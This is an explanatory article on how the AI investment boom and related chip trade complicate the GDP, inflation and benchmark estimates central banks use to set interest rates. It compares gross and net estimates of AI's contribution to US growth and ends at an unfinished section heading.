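# How AI investment and trade distort the data central banks use to set interest rates

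## The July 2026 warning and the data central banks rely on

Central banks set interest rates by judging, largely from statistics on output, prices and jobs, whether an economy is running too hot or too cold. The boom in artificial intelligence (AI) has become large enough to affect those statistics. On 28 July 2026 four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based bank for central banks, warned that the boom makes economies harder to judge and so raises the risk that central banks will set rates wrongly.

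*AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) is a six-page paper, number 130 in the BIS Bulletin series. Staff economists write most of these bulletins, which carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS or its member central banks. Jones's Reuters article from the same day, *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*, left out the notice and reported what "the BIS said". The US Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan all had meetings that week (Axios, *Why AI makes central banking tougher*), which helped the paper find readers.

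The bulletin remains a staff paper, though the BIS has moved close to its position. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech he gave in Mumbai on 10 September as General Manager of the BIS, Hernández de Cos (2026) repeated much of the bulletin's argument, cited it and described AI as making the economy "harder to read". The bank's annual report came out a month before the bulletin. Its opening chapter, BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), also counts the AI boom among the challenges for monetary policy, but focuses more on shortages of power and equipment and the danger of an investment bust than on the difficulty of reading the data.

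### What the bulletin argues

The argument starts with demand, the total that households, firms, governments and foreign buyers spend on a country's output. AI already raises demand. Companies are building data centres and buying chips for them, increasingly with borrowed money. Their orders have increased the value of trade throughout the supply chain, partly by raising prices, so national income in chip-exporting countries such as Korea has grown faster than the volume of production. Share prices have also risen, and households that own shares tend to spend more as their wealth grows. AI firms made up 24% of the value of the US stock market in 2022 and 40% in 2025.

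AI may well raise supply as well as demand, by making workers more productive and so increasing what an economy can produce. Aldasoro and colleagues think the supply effect could matter more, but they regard its size and timing as uncertain, whereas the extra demand is already large and visible.

A central bank that sees fast growth needs to know the cause. If people are simply spending more, output soon nears the limit of what the economy can produce, prices rise, and a higher interest rate is the right response. If the economy has become able to produce more, the same growth may not push up prices, and a higher rate would reduce output and jobs unnecessarily. AI increases both spending and productive capacity, in proportions nobody knows. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore write that AI "blurs cyclical signals", meaning that the usual signs of an upswing or downswing no longer point clearly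 to one cause.

They think AI could raise inflation before lowering it, because the data centres are built first and the productivity gains come later, if they come at all. A modest inflationary effect may, in their view, already have begun. Meanwhile, fear of losing jobs to AI could hold back wages and spending, which would push inflation down.

This creates a risk of what the bulletin calls policy miscalibration, which means setting policy too loose or too tight because the central bank has misjudged the economy. Policy is loose when interest rates are low enough to stimulate spending and tight when they are high enough to restrain it. A central bank will leave rates too low if it overestimates the improvement in supply or underestimates the rise in demand, and too high if it makes the opposite mistake. The bulletin does not say which mistake is more likely, and its evidence is hardly enough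 to tell.

In standard economic models, AI raises inflation early on because households expect to be richer and start spending before the income arrives. This link in the chain is open to dispute. In *AI and monetary policy*, a speech given three weeks before the bulletin, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, thought it hardly realistic that people could know the size and persistence of future productivity gains. People change their habits slowly, and each of them could end up among the losers. If they adjust their spending only as they learn, the early effect on inflation is much smaller. The bulletin contains a partial answer: rising share prices can lift consumption even among households that have formed no view about AI. But this effect depends on the stock market staying high.

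### How much spending is at stake

AI-related investment covers spending on data centres, the servers and chips in them, their power supply and related software. No country's national accounts list it separately, so every estimate depends on which categories it includes. The bulletin's figures show how much that choice matters.

Aldasoro and colleagues report that spending on data centres and factories for information technology (IT) has climbed to 0.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States and to over 1% in Australia. These percentages give an order of magnitude, but they can't be used to rank the two countries' AI investment because the two series cover different things. According to the paper's *Online annex*, the US series covers IT factories and data centres, including the equipment inside the data centres. The Australian series covers all buildings and equipment bought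 by the information, media and telecommunications sectors, which must include many things that have little to do with AI, such as phone networks.

The worldwide figures need even more caution. The bulletin puts global AI-related investment at $500 billion today and reports that the industry expects $3–4 trillion by 2030. According to the annex, the recent values come from the research firm Gartner, and the range for later years runs from forecasts by the bank Goldman Sachs to higher ones by the chief executive of Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips, so its chief executive has an interest in a high forecast.

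It is also unclear what the $3–4 trillion measures. The bulletin compares it with $500 billion "today", as though both were annual amounts, which would mean growth of six to eight times. But the BIS's annual report plots the same projection, by Nvidia's chief executive, as cumulative spending from 2025 to 2030. That would be roughly $500–670 billion a year, not much more than the present rate. The BIS also expects the five largest operators of cloud data centres to spend over $1 trillion across 2025 and 2026, an average of more than $500 billion a year, which exceeds the bulletin's total for the whole world. Such mismatches are common in this field. It is safe to conclude that the spending is already big enough to matter for national statistics, and that the 2030 figure is a sales forecast of uncertain meaning.

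### From data to an interest rate

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is a convenient example because it publishes so much of its reasoning. Congress has given it two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. Its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, pursues them mainly by changing its target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Other interest rates tend to follow, which affects how much households and firms spend. The Fed's *How We Conduct Monetary Policy* explains that the committee may need to raise the range when the economy is overheating or inflation is too high, and lower it when the economy is sluggish or inflation is too low.

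To decide which of these conditions holds, officials look at three main groups of figures:

- Real GDP is the volume of goods and services produced within a country, with price changes removed.
- Inflation is the rate at which consumer prices rise. The United States has two main measures, the consumer price index (CPI) and the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), and it is the PCE index to which the Federal Reserve ties its target of 2% over the longer run. Core inflation leaves out food and energy, whose prices swing a lot.
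- Labour figures, above all the unemployment rate, show how many people who want work have it.

These numbers mean little without benchmarks to compare them with. Growth of 2.5%, for example, is fast for an economy whose capacity grows by 1.5% a year but slow for one whose capacity grows by 4%. The central bank chooses its own benchmark for inflation but has to estimate the others, because nobody can observe them.

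Potential output is the output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. The US Congressional Budget Office, whose estimates appear in FRED's *Real Potential Gross Domestic Product*, describes it as what the economy would produce if it used its capital and labour at a high rate. The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output. The natural rate of unemployment is the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation. It is above zero because some people are always between jobs. The neutral rate, also called the natural rate of interest or r*, is the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Economists state it in real terms, after subtracting inflation.

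Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, called these benchmarks stars, after the asterisks in their symbols, and in Powell (2018), in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, he described the conventional view that policymakers should navigate by them. The best-known chart for doing so is the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993. In the version with a neutral rate that can change over time, it looks like this:

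policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation + a × (inflation − target) + b × (output gap)

The weights a and b express how strongly the central bank reacts. No committee follows the formula mechanically, and the Fed consults surveys and business contacts as well as statistics. But the formula shows where errors can enter. Inflation is measured with a price index, the output gap is calculated from GDP and an estimate of potential output, and the neutral rate is entirely an estimate.

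The Fed's June 2026 projections show the comparison in practice. Eighteen of the committee's 19 members submitted projections, according to The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026); the new chair, Kevin Warsh, did not. The median projections, as tabulated by the research firm Yardeni, put longer-run growth at 2.0% and longer-run unemployment at 4.2%. For 2026, they put growth at 2.2%, year-end unemployment at 4.3% and PCE inflation at 3.6%. By officials' own benchmarks, the labour market was close to balance, growth was slightly above its sustainable pace and inflation was far too high. If officials had believed that the natural rate of unemployment was 5%, they would have seen the same 4.3% as a sign of a worker shortage and a further reason to raise rates.

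Nobody knows these benchmarks very well. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) gives six estimates of the neutral real rate for the last quarter of 2025, ranging from a little under 1% to a little over 3%. It also quotes the Harvard professor John H. Williams, who said of the natural rate in 1931 that "like faith, it is seen by its works." Estimates of the output gap are no more certain. *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, a study of the Fed's own estimates, finds that later revisions to them are as large as the gap itself. An official who believes the economy is 1% above its potential may learn years later that it was at its potential.

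In August 2026, Fed policy looked loose by one estimate of the neutral interest rate and tight by another. The Fed's target range was 3.5–3.75%. Vasco Cúrdia, in the San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026), estimated the neutral real rate at about 1.5%. With inflation near 3%, the real policy rate was only 0.5–0.75%, which made policy somewhat loose, though he stressed that the uncertainty was high. Fed officials' own projections put the longer-run policy rate at 3.1%. By that measure, as Kitco's *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026) noted, the target range was about half a point above neutral.

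The two verdicts differ by 1.4 percentage points, mostly because they use different inflation figures. Cúrdia subtracts actual inflation, which is near 3%, while the officials' figure assumes inflation is back at 2%. That accounts for a full point. The other 0.4 points come from different estimates of the neutral real rate, which is 1.5% for Cúrdia and 1.1% for the officials (their 3.1% neutral rate minus the 2% inflation target). Policy also looks loose if the officials' neutral real rate is combined with actual inflation. The inflation figure can therefore matter more to the verdict than the choice between the two neutral rate estimates, which is a good reason to ask whether it is right.

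### Three ways the data can mislead

A central bank can draw the wrong conclusion from a statistic because the statistic is inaccurate, because someone misreads it, or because the benchmark used to judge it has changed. People who write about AI and economic data often confuse these problems, but the evidence for each is quite different.

A statistic is faulty when it doesn't measure what it is defined to measure. Real GDP, for instance, is meant to measure volumes, which statisticians calculate by dividing the money spent by a price index, called a deflator. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that spending on servers rises by 10% in a year while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 5%. The volume of investment has then grown by about 16%. If the deflator shows no change in price, published growth will be 10%, an error that a better price index would correct.

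A misreading is a wrong conclusion drawn from an accurate statistic. When the price of Korean memory chips rises, Korea can buy more abroad with the same exports, but its real GDP does not rise, because real GDP measures production. An analyst who treats it as a measure of what Koreans can afford to spend will therefore underestimate demand. In the bulletin's main example, which concerns investment, a central bank may mistake strong activity from a temporary boom in building and share prices for a lasting rise in potential output. Jones gave Reuters the reverse example, in which spending on data centres looks like overheating although part of it adds to what the economy can produce. A central bank could make either mistake with the same growth figure, and the two lead to opposite errors in the interest rate.

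A change in the benchmark is harder to detect, because the statistic may be accurate and people may understand it correctly. Powell recounts that between the end of 2013 and 2018, many forecasters cut their estimates of the natural rate of unemployment by roughly one percentage point, which implied room for about 1.6 million more people in work, even though the unemployed had been counted correctly. Misjudging the benchmark can contribute to high inflation. From 1965 to the early 1980s, Fed officials thought the natural rate was well below what economists now estimate for those years. Unemployment therefore looked too high to them, and they were wary of pushing it higher. For most of the period, however, the labour market was tight and was adding to inflation, which eventually reached double digits.

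The bulletin is narrower than its headlines suggest, and is mainly about misreadings and shifted benchmarks. Aldasoro and colleagues write that strong activity is open to misinterpretation, and that the boom may alter the natural rates of interest and unemployment. They say very little about faulty statistics, only that productivity gains are "hard to measure", and they cite a Goldman Sachs note with "(measured) inflation" in its title. When Hernández de Cos spoke of measurement errors in September, he meant errors in estimating potential output and the neutral rate. Neither the bulletin nor his remarks contain evidence that AI has made published GDP or inflation figures wrong.

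The separation is imperfect because economists estimate the benchmarks from the published data. Cúrdia's neutral rate, for example, comes from a model he fitted to US inflation, growth and interest rates from 1987 to the end of 2025. If AI has distorted the recent growth or inflation figures, the distortion already affects his 1.5% estimate. When a central bank subtracts inflation from its policy rate and compares the result with that estimate, the same error can affect both numbers. Whether the two effects add up or partly cancel depends on the model.

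## Why AI spending and its contribution to GDP growth differ

Economists using the same official accounts have credited AI with nine-tenths of US growth in the first half of 2025 and with almost none of the growth over the full year. Most of the gap comes from imports, because companies buy much of their AI equipment abroad and GDP counts only domestic production. Even when the published GDP figure is accurate, a central bank can misread it by mistaking AI spending for domestic production.

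### Why statisticians subtract imports

One way to calculate GDP is to add up what people spend:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Investment includes buildings, equipment, software, research and changes in firms' inventories.

Imports do not reduce GDP, although the minus sign leads many readers to think they do. C, I and G record what buyers paid, whether the goods came from Ohio or Taiwan. GDP excludes foreign production, so statisticians subtract M to take the foreign goods back out. An imported server is added in I and subtracted in M, and the two entries cancel. In *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) carefully calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP".

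A company might spend 100 on a data centre, with 75 going to imported servers and other equipment and 25 to American construction, electrical work and engineering. Investment would rise by 100 (the gross contribution) and imports by 75, so GDP would rise by 25 (the net contribution). If the company already owned an empty hall and spent 75 filling it with imported servers, GDP wouldn't change.

An import share of 75% is realistic for a single data centre. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* gives roughly that figure, though without naming its source. The figure is consistent with *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), which estimates that the server rack alone makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a modern installation. Foreign firms fabricate most of the chips, and much of the server assembly also happens outside the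 United States. The import share is lower for AI-related investment as a whole, because most definitions include software. American companies spend roughly three times as much on software as on computer hardware, and none of the software spending appears in imports of goods.

Suppose a server arrives in December and the buyer installs it in March. In December, imports rise, but inventories rise by the same amount and count as investment, so GDP stays the same. In March, inventories fall and equipment investment rises by the same amount. GDP is right in both quarters as long as statisticians record inventories correctly. But an analyst who compares only equipment investment with imports will wrongly conclude that AI subtracted from growth in December and added to it in March.

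### Why high spending can add nothing to growth

Growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. The invented figures below show AI spending in an economy with a GDP of about 1,000, where three-quarters of the money again goes abroad.

| Year | AI spending | Of which imports | Gross contribution to growth (points) | Net contribution (points) |
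|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | – | – |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 22.5 | −1.0 | −0.25 |

In year 3, companies spend as much as they ever have, but AI contributes nothing to growth. They would have had to spend 60 for AI to add another two percentage points. In year 4, they still spend 50% more than in year 1, but AI lowers growth.

Something similar happened in 2025. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, US investment in information processing equipment and software grew at annualized rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters. An annualized rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Companies spent more in the third quarter than in the first, but the category's gross contribution to GDP growth was much smaller.

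### Gross estimates

The best-known gross estimate comes from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who posted it on 27 September 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his finding that information processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Excluding these categories, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

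Such a small category could account for so much of GDP growth because it was growing very fast while the economy as a whole was growing slowly. Its growth averaged about 28% over the two quarters, and at 4% of GDP, it added about 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth. When GDP growth is this low, a small change in the figure greatly changes the category's share of it. If GDP grows by 1.2%, 1.1 points is 92% of growth. If GDP grows by 1.6%, the average for the two quarters in the data available in January 2026, it is about 70%. The research firm Evercore ISI also arrived at 70% for the same half-year before subtracting imports.

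Furman's categories also include much besides AI. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) points out that information processing equipment includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers. Other writers have dropped this qualification. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, Wells (2026) attributes nearly 92% of growth in that half-year to "AI investments".

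*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026), published by the St. Louis Fed on 12 January 2026, gives another gross estimate, which adds research and development and data centre construction to equipment and software. The estimate is usually quoted as 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025, for instance in Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026). That period is almost certainly wrong. GDP grew at a rate of 4.3% that quarter, so 39% would be 1.7 points. Equipment and software grew at only 5%, so they can have contributed a few tenths of a point at most, and research and data centre construction seem unlikely to have contributed the rest. The paper's abstract refers to the first nine months of 2025, when growth averaged about 2.5%. In that case, 39% is about one point, which is much more plausible.

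Gross estimates of AI spending's contribution to GDP growth in 2025 are much closer in percentage points than as shares of total growth. J.P. Morgan put the contribution at 1.1 points, and Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley cited an estimate of about one point. The shares range from 39% to 92%, mainly because total growth differed so much between the periods measured.

The US economy might still have grown without AI. Furman thought that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, and that other sectors would then have grown faster. He guessed, in "very rough terms", that this could have replaced about half of what AI contributed. In spring 2026 the newsletter Platypus Economics attributed more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters to AI-related spending, but warned that this figure only divides up recorded growth and doesn't estimate what would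 have happened without AI. There are some signs that AI displaced other spending. Knightley found that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row, up to the first quarter of 2026, and thinks the technology boom displaced it. High interest rates could also explain part of the fall.

### Net estimates

Carpinelli and colleagues started from the same categories as Furman and subtracted technology imports. In the first quarter of 2025, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104%, and imports of such goods at 236%. Subtracting imports reduced that quarter's contribution to growth from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. In the second and third quarters, the net contribution was 0.6 and 0.2 points. Carpinelli and colleagues put the average at around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their quarterly figures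 add up to closer to 15%.

The net figures don't support the claim, made by several analysts in 2025, that AI had overtaken consumer spending as the main source of growth. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points in the same three quarters. However, this comparison overstates consumer spending's relative contribution, because the AI figures subtract imports while the consumer figures still include imported goods such as cars and clothes.

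The three economists also used a method that doesn't require matching imports to investment. They totalled the value added (an industry's sales minus the inputs it buys from others) of computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. These industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. This estimate is higher partly because much of these industries' work is unrelated to AI, and partly because value added includes the services that existing data centres sell.

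Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a server rack costing $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year, so a year's sales of computing services from new data centres could be about as large as the investment in the centres. This assumes full use, current rental prices, and that most of the computing goes to final users, such as consumers, foreign customers or AI companies doing research. When a carmaker rents the servers, the computing is an input to its cars, and GDP rises only if the carmaker's own output becomes more valuable.

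The lowest estimates come from Goldman Sachs. In an interview early in 2026, its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. He explained, in a longer quotation in Wilkins's *Goldman Sachs Researchers Make Startling Claim About AI's Effects* (2026), that a fall in net exports offsets the rise in investment, and that much of the spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and Korea instead. The bank's estimate was slightly higher by 8 September 2026. Its *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) puts the current net contribution at about 0.1 points.

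Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes the estimate of zero and puts AI's contribution to 2025 GDP growth at 0.4 percentage points, or 0.6 if BEA had fully captured investment in IT equipment. It argues that the zero estimate leaves out data-centre buildings and non-IT equipment, as well as AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. The case for including buildings is good, because they are the part of a data centre most clearly produced in the United States.

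The fullest public account of how to calculate a net figure is a Federal Reserve staff note of 17 July 2026, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Like the BIS bulletin, it represents only its authors' views. They add up four categories: software, data centres, power facilities, and computers with their peripheral equipment. For each one they calculate, in essence:

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × real growth in the quarter (%) × 4

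A category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 5% in a quarter contributes 0.02 × 5 × 4 = 0.4 percentage points to annualized GDP growth. The 4 converts quarterly growth to an annual rate. The full formula has a second, usually tiny, term that corrects for compounding.

Soto and colleagues then add net exports (exports minus imports) of computers, peripherals and parts. These trade figures include consumer purchases, such as students' laptops, as well as servers for data centres. To remove the consumer purchases, they scale the figures down by the share of capital goods, such as machinery, in all trade in capital and consumer goods. If that share were 60%, they would count 60% of computer imports. But when imports jump because companies are buying servers, nearly all of the extra machines go to businesses, so the scaling removes too much of the jump and the net contribution probably comes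 out too high.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. They count power facilities, which also serve factories and homes. They leave out communication equipment, although data centres use a lot of it, because the category also covers things like broadcast transmitters. And the only imports they subtract are computer hardware, which makes up about half of AI-related imports by the count of Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed.

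Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports that GDP grew at a rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. AI-related investment contributed 1.18 percentage points before subtracting net imports of 0.45 points, which left 0.73. AI's share of growth was therefore 56% before subtracting imports and 35% after.

Knightley's estimates of AI's share of growth range from 36% to 50% for the same period, depending on what he counts. He looked at growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, using data available in August. All information processing equipment, software and data centre construction accounted for 50% of growth. Computers, peripherals and software alone accounted for 44%. When he added data centres to this narrower group and subtracted net imports of computers and semiconductors, the share fell to 36%. Chip prices had surged, so he used a price index for electronic components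 to convert the trade figures into volumes before subtracting them. He considers 36% the fairest figure and settles on about a third.

GDP grew by about 2% over that year, so 36% is roughly 0.7 percentage points, several times what Goldman Sachs found at about the same time. Software probably explains much of the difference, since Knightley counts all of it and there are hardly any software imports to subtract. His percentages are also out of date. They use second-quarter growth of 1.5%, the rate still given in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 26 August. BEA has since raised that rate to 2.2%.

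Such calculations should combine contributions to growth rather than add up inflation-adjusted dollars, because simple addition gives the components the wrong weights when relative prices change a lot. The economist Menzie Chinn makes this point in Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026), noting that import prices of computers had risen about 15% faster than software prices in a year.

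### Two estimates with opposite signs

Two estimates of AI's effect on US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 differ in sign. The negative estimate is from Eli Nir, a strategist at TD Securities, whose figures appear in FXStreet's *US GDP*.

| Fourth quarter of 2025, percentage points | TD Securities | Soto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | +0.7 | +0.75 |
| Trade in AI-related goods | −1.3 | −0.61 |
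| Net contribution | −0.6 | +0.14 |
| Date of estimate | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| GDP growth as then published | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Nir and the Fed economists almost agree on investment. Nearly the whole gap between their estimates comes from trade, mainly from which imports they count as AI-related. Nir subtracts semiconductors as well as computers, while the Fed economists subtract only computers, peripherals and parts. The Fed economists also offset imports with exports and scale both down to exclude consumer goods.

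Subtracting all imported semiconductors from AI investment makes its net contribution too low, and subtracting none makes it too high. When an American firm builds an imported chip into a server, investment includes the server's full price, so the chip must be subtracted to leave only the American part. But a chip that goes into an American car should not be subtracted from AI investment. The true figure for that quarter is probably between −0.6 and +0.14.

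The estimates also rest on different data. Nir used BEA's first estimate for the quarter. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), published on 9 April 2026, lowered the growth estimate to 0.5%, mainly because of lower investment. By November 2026 the estimate was 0.2%. These revisions make contributions expressed as a percentage of growth unreliable. A gross contribution of 0.75 percentage points is 54% of growth if GDP grew by 1.4%, 150% if it grew by 0.5%, and 375% if it grew by 0.2%.

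An imported server should have no net effect on GDP, because it is added as investment and subtracted as an import. AI's contribution to growth can still be negative if companies switch from American to foreign suppliers, which shrinks the American part of their purchases. Timing is the more likely explanation here. Equipment that arrived late in 2025 and went into service early in 2026 would count first as imports and only later as investment in equipment. The Fed economists' gross figure rose from 0.75 to 1.18 points in the following quarter, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Over 2025 as a whole, Nir found AI's contribution essentially flat, much as Hatzius did.

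### The third quarter of 2026

On 29 October 2026, BEA reported that GDP had grown at a rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, while a surge in imports of computer chips and similar goods weighed on growth (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Less than a month later, BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth to 4.3% (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Brown attributed the revision to the AI buildout, software and consumer spending (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

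That is a fair account of spending but not of production, as Chinn showed two days later in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). He found that BEA had raised its figures for both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, and that the two made roughly equal and opposite contributions to growth. In August, he had said in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) that the net effect was also about zero in earlier quarters, except the second.

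By this calculation, nearly all of the 4.3% came from outside AI. But Chinn's method tends to give a low figure for AI, because he subtracts semiconductor imports, as Nir does, and leaves out data centre and power station construction, which is largely domestic. Inventories may also lower his figure. In October BEA named a build-up of inventories, together with equipment, as the main source of the rise in investment. If some of those inventories were imported AI hardware awaiting installation, Chinn's calculation subtracts the imports from AI's contribution but credits the inventory increase to the rest of the economy.

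### What a rate-setter can infer

The gross increase in AI spending, which includes imports, is useful for judging companies' need for credit or the pressure on the world's chip factories, but it is a poor guide to the pressure on American workers and factories. The output gap in the Taylor rule doesn't have this problem, because GDP already excludes imports, but officials' forecasts can. If officials expect data centre spending to rise by 1% of GDP and add a full percentage point to their growth forecast, while three-quarters of the money goes abroad, they will overestimate the direct effect by three-quarters of a point and may set rates too high. In a bust, they could overestimate the fall in growth and set rates too low, because much of the lost spending would have gone to foreign suppliers.

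The net figure better measures AI's direct effect on US output, but it leaves out what shareholders spend when AI raises share prices. AI can therefore still add to demand substantially when its net contribution is near zero. Chinn cites a 2026 study by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. That would be about two-thirds of a percentage point of GDP growth, more than Morningstar's estimate for investment, though AI was not the only source of the new wealth. Knightley estimates that the rise in wealth since late 2022 has increased consumption by 0.44% of GDP. His figure is a level of spending, so it adds to growth only while it is still rising.

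A large subtraction for imports in the GDP calculation does not indicate weakness either. Econbrowser notes that American producers make few substitutes for the imported hardware, so a company that buys foreign chips takes few orders away from domestic producers.

Neither figure measures how fast the economy would have grown without AI, partly because that depends on what the central bank does. If the Fed keeps interest rates higher because of AI spending, other sectors grow more slowly. Morningstar suggests that AI's main effect so far could be higher interest rates, with little gain in GDP. The contributions also don't measure future supply. An imported server adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it, but once it is running, it adds as much to the country's productive capacity as an identical server made in Texas.

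## What the national accounts miss or misplace

Estimates of AI's net contribution to growth take the official figures as given, but some economists think those figures leave out part of what AI adds to American output. Some of the supposed gaps are real faults in the figures, while others come from misreading accurate figures.

### Servers recorded as running costs

GDP counts final products, so statisticians have to separate investment from intermediate inputs, the goods and services a firm uses up in making something else. A chip that a manufacturer builds into a server is an intermediate input, and its value enters GDP when a data centre operator buys the server. But if BEA mistakes the finished server for an intermediate input, it leaves the server out of investment, and GDP is too low by the server's full price. If the server is imported, BEA still subtracts it as an import, even though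 it never added it as investment.

Such mistakes are possible because BEA has to judge which goods are investment. For its first estimate of the fourth quarter of 2025, it derived computer investment from manufacturers' shipments and trade data rather than by asking data centre operators what they bought.

Goldman Sachs economists argued in September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Official GDP captured only $45 billion of it, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. The missing $115 billion is about 0.4% of GDP, or roughly 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. Morningstar's two figures for 2025 imply a similar gap of 0.2 points.

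GDP is supposed to count a semiconductor only when someone buys the laptop containing it, so Fortune's example of the problem, which is exactly this case, shows nothing missing. Goldman's argument holds only for chips whose value isn't counted in a later sale, and these have probably become a smaller share of the total. In a March 2025 note quoted in Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* (2025), the bank expected AI spending to shift towards servers and networking hardware, which the accounts would probably record as investment. Recorded investment in computing equipment has since risen to about $400 billion a year, nearly triple its 2023 level.

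Company reports can't show how much AI investment is still missing from the national accounts. As Soto and colleagues note, the big technology firms' capital expenditure includes land and projects unrelated to AI, and leaves out data centres that the firms lease. Some is also spent on data centres abroad. Microsoft, for example, promised only that "more than half" of its $80 billion for fiscal 2025 would be spent in the United States.

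### Chips designed in America and made abroad

There is better evidence for a gap involving Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States and pays foreign contractors, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It sells most of them abroad to foreign server makers, who sell finished servers to American data centres. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), a report by the AI research group Epoch AI, uses invented prices to show how Nvidia's contribution is left out of GDP. In its example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and an American company pays $50,000 for it as part of a server.

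| Per chip | What the accounts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| US investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports (Nvidia's share) | +$30,000 | 0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, but no export offsets it. Customs officers record no export because the chip isn't shipped from the United States. Nvidia doesn't license its designs to TSMC, so the money doesn't appear among exports of intellectual property either. If the chip goes to a European data centre, the US accounts subtract no import but still omit the $30,000 export.

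This problem mostly doesn't affect Apple's income. Apple imports iPhones at roughly the price it pays the manufacturer and adds its markup when it sells them in the United States, so GDP includes the markup. For sales abroad, its foreign affiliates usually send the markup to the United States as a payment for intellectual property.

Epoch AI estimates that the gap has lowered published US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, three times Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's entire net contribution. BEA confirmed to Epoch AI that it lacks data on such sales, because the goods never cross the US border. When BEA reviewed the question in 2014, international guidelines already called for counting such sales as exports. BEA made no change, partly because it lacked the data and partly after objections that counting foreign-made goods as US exports would undermine efforts to promote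 manufacturing at home. New guidelines from 2025 are more explicit, but BEA took five years to adopt the previous set. Taiwan follows the guidelines and counts only what its own firms earn, so no country's GDP includes Nvidia's share.

The mechanism is convincing, but the 0.3 points are approximate. Epoch AI uses the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in for the missing output. If some chips enter the country at cost, this makes the estimate too high. Profit also excludes some American expenses that belong in output, which makes the estimate too low. Epoch AI warns that the gap could reach almost two points of growth a year by the end of 2028, but this projection deserves much less weight because it simply extends Nvidia's recent exponential growth.

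Gross domestic income (GDI) offers a partial check. It measures the same production as GDP by adding up wages, profits and taxes, so it includes Nvidia's profits. In the BEA release of 25 November 2026, real GDI grew 2.3% in the second quarter and 4.4% in the third, both 0.1 percentage points faster than GDP. The faster GDI growth fits Epoch AI's account, but GDI has its own errors, which could easily hide or create a gap of this size. In the first quarter of 2026, its level was 0.9% below GDP, even though it includes income that GDP misses.

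Adding Epoch AI's figure to Goldman's would probably count many of the same dollars twice, because Goldman started from the revenue of US companies that supply AI infrastructure, and Nvidia is the largest of them. The missing output is also weak evidence of overheating, because most of it is profit on designs that already exist, and Nvidia needs few extra American workers to sell another chip.

### Imports that arrive before the investment figures

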